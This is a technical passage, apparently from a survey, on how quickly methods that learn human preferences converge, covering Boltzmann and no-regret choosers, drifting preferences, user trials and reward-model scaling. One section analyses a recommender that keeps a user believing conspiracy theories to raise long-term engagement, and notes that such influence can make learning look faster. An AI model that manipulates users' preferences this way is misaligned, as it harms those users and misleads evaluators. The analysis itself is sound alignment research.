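### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

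The other kind of person in the paper chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards. She never becomes a no-regret learner, because with a fixed β she keeps making mistakes even when her estimates are perfect. These mistakes let the observer learn about the options she likes less.

The paper assumes that her estimates approach the true rewards. Specifically, the largest error in her estimates at each step, summed over T steps, must be at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. The observer, which knows β, counts how often she has picked each option and converts these frequencies into rewards as if she had chosen in the same way throughout. It must also know the sum of the rewards, because her choices determine the rewards only up to an added constant.

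With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in any estimated reward after n choices is then at most

(2 / (κ · β)) · √(2 · ln(2kn / ε) / n) + f(n) / (κ · n)

where k is the number of options and κ is the smallest choice probability (the smaller of the observed and the true one). The left-hand term is sampling noise, and the right-hand term comes from the person's own learning. Both contain 1/κ. The table takes κ at its true value and assumes f(n) = √n and ε = 0.05.

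| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest choice probability, κ | 0.090 | 0.0024 |
| 1/κ | 11 | 424 |
| Multiplier on the noise, 2/(κ · β) | 22 | 283 |
| Choices until the bound falls to 0.1 | 2.2 million | 590 million |

These numbers are far too pessimistic to use as forecasts. If the person already knows her rewards, 1,260 choices at β = 1 and 4,730 at β = 3 are enough to reduce the standard error of the gap between A and C to 0.1. The bound is higher because the proof allows for an error of order 1/√n in every frequency, including the smallest. But the frequency of an option she picks with probability κ has an error of only about √(κ/n), so the number of choices needed grows like 1/κ, not 1/κ² as in the bound. The bound proves that averaging works, and at what rate, but its factor of more than 250 between the two people isn't a realistic estimate.

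The term for the person's own learning reflects a more realistic problem. Suppose both people start out thinking that C is as good as B and learn after 100 choices that it is worse. After 1,000 choices, averaging gives a gap between A and C of about 1.86 for the β = 1 person and 1.65 for the β = 3 person, instead of 2. The β = 3 person picks C four or five times in her first 100 choices and only about twice in the next 900, so most of the evidence about C comes from before she learned it was worse. After 10,000 choices, the estimates are 1.99 and 1.94. Discarding the first 100 choices would remove the problem, but the observer would have to know when each person stopped learning.

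The bound also applies only after she has picked every option at least once, which takes the β = 3 person 424 choices on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that with very many options this wait may be too long for the guarantee to be useful. They prove a similar result for tasks with several states, where errors count for less in states she seldom visits.

Four entries in the paper's table of results, all for the Boltzmann learner, are only conjectures. If they hold, an observer can match her eventual Boltzmann policy and find her best option, in tasks with one state and in tasks with several. The conjectured total error in the policy grows like √T and doesn't contain κ.

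The averaging bound already implies a weaker result for a single menu. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one. It is still an open question whether an observer can avoid depending on the person's rarest choice. The paper contains no experiments, so it is also unknown how well either kind of learner describes real people.

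### What the order of choices reveals

Averaging ignores the order in which a person makes her choices. An observer who knows her learning rule can use that order to infer how much worse one option is than another, even when she is a no-regret learner.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study rules of this kind. Under one of them, the person tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward so far is well below the best average. If she plans to make T choices in all, "well below" means by at least

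2 · √(2 · ln T / n)

where n is the number of times she has tried each remaining option. This margin shrinks as she gains experience, so she drops a bad option early and a nearly good one late. With T = 10,000 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, she drops C after about 74 tries and B after about 295. An observer that knows the rule can put these two numbers into the formula and get gaps of 1 and 0.5.

When rewards vary at random, the observer's error scales as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is now the number of times she tried the option. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even if it is given her rule. Someone who rarely tries bad options is therefore harder to learn from, like the β = 3 person who seldom picks C. Their simulations show the same pattern.

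This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because some no-regret learners follow rules that reveal only their favourite option. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses at random for a fixed period, about 460 of the 10,000 choices, and then always takes whichever option did best. She stops exploring at the same point whatever the size of the gaps, so an observer can't infer them. The rules that Guo and colleagues can invert are standard computer algorithms. They leave randomised rules to future work, though people often randomise their choices.

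In tasks with several steps, an observer can infer a person's rewards by comparing her policy before and after she improves it. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that each new policy is a Boltzmann policy based on the long-run values of actions under the old one. Two consecutive policies and the transition probabilities are then enough to determine the reward function up to potential shaping. In their test in a small grid world, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, and an agent trained on the inferred rewards scored 5.68, the best possible score.

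In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 steps of behaviour after each improvement. It scored higher on average than the learner for three of the four learning methods tested, and slightly lower for the fourth. So the observer doesn't have to wait for the person to become an expert. But for a single menu, the method adds nothing to the Boltzmann formula, because the person's new choice probabilities already determine the rewards up to a constant.

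### Paying a no-regret learner

An observer that can pay the person doesn't need to know her rule. But the halving search from the section on payments no longer works, because a no-regret learner responds to her whole history and may take a long time to react to a new payment. If she has so far earned K more in total than any single option would have given her, her no-regret guarantee doesn't limit what she does for about the next K rounds.

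*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. The system starts by paying 1 for each option. After every round, it slightly lowers the payment for the option she chose and raises the others, keeping the sum the same. If it underpays an option relative to the others, she tends to avoid that option, so the payment for it rises. Over time, the average payments approach values that make her indifferent between the options. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, they approach 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Reversing the signs of the differences between these payments gives the differences between the rewards.

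This method recovers every reward gap for any no-regret learner, which an observer cannot do by watching alone. But the number of rounds grows like 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. If the learner's regret over T rounds can be as large as C · √T, no method can guarantee an accuracy of ε in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, which is 100 rounds for C = 1 and ε = 0.05. For someone who never errs and responds to each payment at once, the number of questions grows only like ln(1/ε). The convergence rate therefore depends on whether the person is still learning. The total paid grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

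### Preferences that drift

So far in this section, the rewards have stayed the same while the person learned about them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, 2024) point out that preferences themselves can change considerably while someone uses a recommender system or a chatbot. Their example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

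A learner that ignores such changes can infer preferences that the person never had. Suppose the β = 1 person has rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C in the first half of a long record, and −1, 0 and 1 in the second half. Over the whole record she picks A 38% of the time, B 24% and C 38%. A learner that fits a single reward function to this record estimates equal rewards for A and C and a lower reward for B, although B was always her second choice.

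Slow drift also limits accuracy. Suppose the gap between A and C changes by 0.0001 with every choice the β = 1 person makes. If she makes 20 choices a day, that is 0.73 a year. A learner that uses only her last n choices has a standard error of 3.55/√n for this gap, which is the earlier figure of 1,260 choices for 0.1 written as a formula. Its oldest choice is out of date by 0.0001 · n. The sum of the two,

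3.55 / √n + 0.0001 · n

is a simple bound on the typical error. It is lowest at about 680 choices, where the noise is 0.136 and the drift 0.068, for a total of about 0.20. With fewer choices the noise is larger, and with more the drift is. A learner that kept 10,000 choices would reduce the noise to 0.036, but the drift term would be 1. The estimate never settles, however long the learner watches.

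When a person's preferences drift, methods that would all converge if her preferences were fixed differ in the lowest error they can reach. That error also depends on how often she provides data. The table compares three sources of data when the gap drifts by 0.002 a day. The questions in the last row include a payment that keeps the β = 3 person close to indifferent between A and C.

| Data | Noise | Best window | Error bound |
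|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, 20 menu choices a day | 3.55/√n | 680 choices (34 days) | 0.20 |
| β = 3, 20 menu choices a day | 6.88/√n | 1,060 choices (53 days) | 0.32 |
| β = 3, one question a day | 0.66/√n | 30 questions (30 days) | 0.18 |

Asking a person one good question a day is better than recording 20 of their choices. But more informative data help less when preferences drift. If a method needs a quarter as many observations to reach the same noise level, its error bound falls by only 37%. Without more informative data, halving the bound would require preferences to drift eight times more slowly.

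In practice, the speed at which a person's preferences drift is unknown. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains that the drift error can't be measured directly because there is only one observation of the person's preferences at each moment. The method in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) can still choose a window from the data alone, and its error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives a similar guarantee for classification when the speed of the drift varies. In simulations in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018), the best window was 20 observations for one classifier under fast drift and 50 under moderate drift.

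Some IRL methods already allow the reward function to change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) updates its estimate with a constant step size, so new data always influence the estimate, which can therefore follow a reward function that occasionally jumps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) divides a demonstration into segments and fits a separate reward function to each. This suits abrupt changes but leaves less data for each estimate.

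Another response is to stop trying to learn the person's current preferences. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, let an adversary change the preferences between episodes of a task. In each state the system offers two options and observes which one wins. Its total regret over T episodes grows like T^(2/3), so its average regret goes to zero, although halving it takes about eight times as many episodes. This is possible because regret compares the system with the best single policy for the whole period. If the person's preferences reverse halfway through, that policy may suit her poorly at any given time.

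### Preferences that the system changes

Drift is harder to deal with when the system causes it. Carroll and colleagues model this with an MDP in which the person's reward function depends on her state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he values seeing one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then values each one at +100, but he returns to his original state if the system stops. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's reward at each moment, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to keep him a believer, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss of 100. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

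Learning Bob's preferences once and then optimising them doesn't solve the problem. If the system happens to learn them while he is a believer, it will keep him a believer. Optimising someone's initial preferences can even change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he is then unhappy at every step.

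They compare eight objectives for a system whose user can change, and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective permits influence only if the result scores at least as well as the system doing nothing, under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. These toy examples show that common objectives can reward influence, but not how often real systems exert it.

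Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can influence people's judgement. In one condition of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 participants worked with a biased AI system that they believed was a person. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block of trials to 55.28% in the last. This is a small change in a simple task, and it concerns judgement rather than preference.

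A system can seem to learn people's preferences faster than it does if it also changes them. Suppose it predicts that Bob wants conspiracy theories, shows him some, and he comes to want them. Its error falls quickly because his preferences have moved towards its estimate, and it would score well on a test against his later choices. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare him with people who hadn't used the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring and limiting this influence should be part of the alignment problem, alongside satisfying the preferences people already have.

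If a person's preferences change, someone also has to decide which of them the system should learn before counting how many observations it needs. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this question has a single correct answer.

### Behaving for the learner

People may also choose differently because they know something is learning from them. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) notes that classical IRL treats the learner as a passive observer that can't affect what the expert does. Its counterexample is a robot that opens doors for someone walking through a maze. Her route depends on which doors the robot opens as well as on where she wants to go.

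People can change their behaviour just because they know about the learner. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an online experiment that gave participants different information about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether they would get personalised recommendations. The groups behaved differently, and participants adapted their behaviour when they thought it would get them better recommendations. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI system assesses them, because they believe it values analytical qualities. Both kinds of behaviour violate the assumption that a choice depends only on the rewards of the options.

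Someone who acts to get better recommendations is in effect teaching the system. Suppose the β = 3 person wants a recommender to learn that B is a good second choice, so she deliberately picks B from the full menu one time in five. If the recommender takes her choices literally, its estimate of the gap between A and B converges to 0.39 instead of 1. It then calculates that a gamble between A and C needs an 81% chance of A to be as good as B, when the correct figure is 50%. It therefore rejects a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, even though she prefers that gamble to B.

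Teaching could instead make learning much faster if she and the learner shared a convention. If they agree that she shows her favourite first and her second choice next, two choices convey the whole ranking of A, B and C. A learner that watches her ordinary choices from the full menu needs to see about 22 of them to be reasonably sure that she prefers B to C.

The convention fails if she doesn't know about it. If she is simply choosing but the learner interprets her choices as teaching, it will get her favourite wrong whenever her first choice is a mistake, which happens about one time in 20. Designers could reduce the risk by telling people how the system interprets their choices, though the recommendation experiment suggests that this would also change what they choose.

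## Measuring convergence speed with real people

The counts so far apply to invented people whose rewards we know. Finding out which method converges faster for real people requires a trial, which is difficult mainly because nobody knows a participant's true rewards.

Researchers can give participants a reward function and ask them to act on it. In the user study in *CRED* (2026), which is about robots that design their own questions, participants answered six comparisons per task. They were told, for example, that the robot could cross grass but that such routes might be less energy efficient. The researchers could then compare each learned reward function with the one the instructions defined. This measures the error directly, but people may follow instructions more consistently, or less, than they pursue their own tastes.

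Alternatively, a trial can let participants keep their own preferences and test each method on choices it hasn't seen. This is closer to what we care about, but a wrong prediction may be due to the participant's mistake rather than the method's. A trial should use both approaches if it has the resources.

### The same people in new situations

Differences between people can easily be larger than differences between methods. If one team tested the questions with payments on the β = 3 person and another tested them on the β = 1 person, the method would look more than six times as fast in the first trial as in the second. Every participant should therefore use every method. If there are two methods, half the participants should start with each, because practice helps whichever method comes second.

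In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), fifteen people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once by giving five demonstrations, steering the arm from a keyboard, and once by giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons that the learner had picked. Participants then watched the arm act on each learned reward function, and significantly more of them thought it did the task better when it had learned from both a demonstration and comparisons.

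The arm performed these tests in arrangements it hadn't trained in, which exposed a fault that a test in the training arrangement would probably have missed. The method that used only demonstrations had often given too much weight to avoiding the block, so in an arrangement where the block was closer, the arm sometimes didn't even try to reach the goal.

Bıyık and colleagues chose the amounts of data so that a simulated person would teach the arm about equally well either way. Real people did worse with demonstrations, probably because many struggled to steer the arm. But the trial measured opinions of the result at only one amount of data for each method, so it can't show how fast either converged.

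Bıyık and colleagues compared two ways of picking questions by mixing both kinds into one random sequence of 30, so participants didn't know which method had produced which question. One method picked the questions expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. The other also considered how hard each question would be for the person to answer. Participants rated the second method's questions as easier, and in both simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour it had learned.

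### Minutes as well as answers

Combining demonstrations with comparisons made participants wait, which a count of observations doesn't capture. The learner took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting, and several participants complained. Participants overall didn't rate the combination as significantly easier to use than demonstrations alone.

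A trial can avoid this problem by fixing how long people spend giving feedback instead of how many answers they give. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each of two tools. One tool showed pairs of robot behaviours, and the other let participants compare whole groups. The policies trained with the group tool earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for those trained with the pairs tool. That is 61% more, but the researchers could not claim statistical significance with so few participants.

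The effort a method requires of people also matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports that 12 people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while 12 who corrected a robot by moving its arm rated it at 31.7. The second group came from an earlier study, so differences in the people or the tasks may explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

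Measures of convergence speed should also count the data used for calibration. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people for five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five known reward functions. To infer each reward function, they estimated the person's β separately for each kind of feedback, using that person's responses under the other four. This worked better for demonstrations than assuming β = 1, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost without error. Each inference from five demonstrations therefore also relied on 20 others. If the estimate of β is reused for many later tasks, this adds few demonstrations per task, but a single task requires 25 demonstrations in total.

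The study doesn't settle whether demonstrations or comparisons are better, because Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the controls for demonstrations hard to handle. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative when β was high and comparisons when it was low. Someone with a low β chooses erratically among all possible actions and will often do something uninformative, whereas a learner that offers only two options can pick them so that either answer is useful. Demonstrations could therefore be more informative in a trial with experts, and comparisons in a trial with beginners.

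### Asking the same question twice

Asking people the same question twice measures how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of chatbot responses, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally judged one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance.

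These numbers limit how well any method can do. If a person picks her usual answer with probability p, independently each time, her two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. If all the comparisons were equally hard for her, even a perfect model of her preferences would predict only 80% of her answers. If some were easy and others were toss-ups, the limit would be lower, down to 68%. A method whose accuracy levels off at 75% may therefore have little left to learn, but without the repeated comparisons, an evaluator might mistake the plateau for a flaw in the method.

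Repeating a question also helps to estimate β. When asked twice to choose between A and B, the person with β = 1 gives the same answer 61% of the time, and the person with β = 3 does so 91% of the time.

The repeated questions should come after a delay, so that people don't just remember their answers, and with the options in reverse order, because someone who always picks the option on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that took both precautions when asking people to rate how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. Participants repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases. To check that they were paying attention, the study also included pairs of identical texts, which received the highest score in 46 of 48 judgments. Repeats can't detect a stable bias, though, because a person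 who makes the same mistake every time still gives consistent answers.

### Simulated choosers

Most comparisons of feedback types use simulated people, because they take few resources to run and their true rewards are known. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions of groups of similar situations. They trained on 10,000 items of each type in ten simulated environments, mostly robots learning to move. Descriptions usually led to the best behaviour and were less sensitive to noise than ratings or comparisons.

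But 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 comparisons, so equal numbers of each do not mean equal effort. The simulation also left out every comparison in which the two rewards were close, and the repeated chatbot judgments show that real people are least consistent in those cases. Metz and colleagues added noise in some experiments, but they describe its form as a simple assumption and recommend studies with people to find realistic values.

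They also found that a learned reward function that correlated well with the true one didn't reliably produce good behaviour. In one environment, the learned rewards matched the true ones closely but the trained robot still performed poorly, while in another the match was weak and the robot was nearly as good as an expert. Evaluators should therefore test a system's actions to find out how well it will act, and use a separate test to find out what the person prefers.

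The few direct checks of simulated feedback against real people give mixed results. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), robots trained on ratings from eight people performed only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings, although people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs of robot movements in which most labellers preferred the one with less true reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A simulated labeller that chooses by true reward would disagree with most people on those pairs. The five volunteers in that study could also see each movement's score and use it as a tiebreaker, which probably brought their other answers closer to the simulation.

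Instructions can also make people behave more like the simulation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that when people were taught to judge a clip by the rewards it contains, a model that assumes they judge this way predicted their choices better. Such teaching may be a good way to collect data, but in a trial it gives an advantage to whichever method assumes the model people were taught. A trial should use the same instructions for every method and include participants' ordinary choices in the test.

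### When learning curves cross

Suppose a trial has avoided all these problems. A single final score can still mislead, because the better method at one amount of data may be the worse one at another. The following numbers are invented. One method assumes that people care about only two features of an option. It learns these quickly, but it never learns about anything else that matters to them. A more flexible method makes no such assumption and needs more data. After n observations, the share of held-out pairs that each puts in the wrong order is

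two-feature method: 0.12 + 2/n

flexible method: 2/√n

| Observations | Two-feature method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 45% |
| 50 | 16% | 28% |
| 200 | 13% | 14% |
| 500 | 12% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 4% |

The two-feature method does better below about 243 observations and the flexible method does better above that, so a benchmark that stopped at 50 observations would rank them differently from one that stopped at 500.

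The ranking also depends on the accuracy required. To get the error down to 20%, the two-feature method needs 25 observations and the flexible method needs 100. For 15%, they need 67 and 178. For 10%, the flexible method needs 400, and the two-feature method never gets that low.

The time each observation takes can change when one method overtakes another. Suppose an observation takes 10 seconds for the two-feature method and 30 seconds for the flexible one. After 360 observations each, the flexible method has the lower error, 10.5% against 12.6%, but it has taken three hours and the two-feature method has taken one. After one hour, the flexible method has 120 observations and an error of 18%. When both methods are given equal time, the flexible method takes the lead after about 133 minutes.

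Even when the error is averaged over the whole curve, the ranking of the methods depends on where the curve ends. Between 20 and 500 observations, the two-feature method has the lower average error, 13.3% against 14.9%, although its error is the higher of the two by 500. Between 20 and 2,000, the flexible method has a much lower average.

If 15 people take part, and the difference between the two methods' errors varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average difference extends about 4.4 points either way. The two-feature method's 12-point lead at 50 observations would be clear, but the flexible method's 3.5-point lead at 500 would not be distinguishable from zero. A small trial is therefore likely to detect the early lead but miss the later one. Locating the crossing precisely is even harder, because confirming the one-point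 difference at 200 observations would take nearly 400 people.

These intervals have to come from the variation between people. Fifteen people who answer 100 questions each don't provide 1,500 independent results, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Evaluators should also choose which budgets to compare before they see the results, because picking the point on the curve with the largest gap will often produce a winner by chance.

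### Reward models for language models

For language models, the learning curve usually shows how much better a model's responses become as the number of comparisons grows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the improvement with M comparisons is roughly proportional to

√(ln M)

The improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases it by about 12%, and doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

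Growth is slow because good responses are rare. Comparisons can only help a system find the best of the responses they cover. If quality varies like draws from a bell curve, the best of m draws is about √(2 · ln m) standard deviations above the average, so each further gain needs many more draws. Aouad and colleagues prove that the same law holds when every comparison is error-free. The slow growth is therefore weak evidence that preferences are slow to learn, since a reward function could be nearly right long before the curve stops rising.

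The curve can also flatten because developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its original behaviour. If this limit is a KL divergence of K, and M is the number of comparisons, the improvement grows like the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. With K fixed at 8, and ignoring constants, the curve would level off at about 3,000 comparisons, even if the reward model kept improving. A fair trial should adjust K to the amount of data for every method.

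The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, and the results fit the law closely. However, a large reward model supplied all the answers in place of people.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper curve. It compares offline learning, which collects all its comparisons from the original model's responses, with a method that updates the model as answers arrive and asks about responses whose rewards are uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched what offline learning achieved with 200,000. The two papers' results are compatible because Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen before anything is known about their rewards.

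Here too the chooser was simulated, by a reward model trained on real human feedback. It picked its answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumes, and the same simulator then judged the results. The tenfold saving is good evidence that choosing comparisons as learning proceeds can help a lot when the assumed form of the errors is right. These experiments did not test whether the saving would be the same with real people. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, in which a million comparisons would match a billion used in offline learning. Their experiments stopped at 200,000 comparisons, so the projection extends the offline learning curve by a factor of 5,000.

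### Pooling people who disagree

A reward model for a chatbot usually learns from many people at once. Suppose 70% of them have the β = 3 person's preferences between A and B, and the other 30% are equally consistent but prefer B by the same amount. Together they pick A 68% of the time. A learner that fits one reward function with β = 3 estimates a gap of 0.25 between A and B. The true gap is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, and the average across everyone is 0.4.

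More data makes the estimate more precise but not correct for anyone. The learner always predicts A, so its accuracy soon settles at 68%, which looks like fast convergence on a plot. The 68% combines 95% accuracy for the majority with 5% for the minority, so a trial should draw a separate curve for each group. A learner that knew each person's group could reach 95% for everyone.

Real disagreement is harder to interpret. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was lower on the arts and daily life than on law and science. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on these judgments, and its own model reached 65.7% on held-out pairs. But a model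 that always chose the report most experts would prefer could predict an expert's choice better than another expert does. By the same reasoning as for repeated questions, it could match a new expert up to 83% of the time, so there may be more left to learn than the paper suggests.

The agreement rate also can't show whether the experts have different values or are each inconsistent. If each expert gave the same answer to a repeated question only 71% of the time, they might all share the same preferences. Asking each expert some questions twice would help tell these cases apart.

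Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, study how the number of values in a pool affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With K values and Q examples in each group of similar examples, they bound the error by

2 · K · Q² · e^(−Q/45)

To keep this below 5%, Q has to be about 760 for one value, 880 for ten and 1,000 for a hundred. The number needed per value therefore grows only with the logarithm of K, so the total grows slightly faster than K.

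These figures aren't usable sample sizes, because the theorem holds only with a certain probability. With ten values, the main text's formula for that probability is negative unless Q is at least 160,000. The experiments support the theorem's general direction. Im and Li trained a language model on statements expressing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personal values, such as avoiding risk, and it learned to separate preferred from rejected answers more slowly with more values. However, they measured speed in training steps, so the result is partly about computation.

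The values in these experiments also don't conflict. Each concerns different statements and has its own correct answers, so a model with enough examples can learn them all. But a single reward function can't fit two people who answer the same question in opposite ways, however many examples are available.
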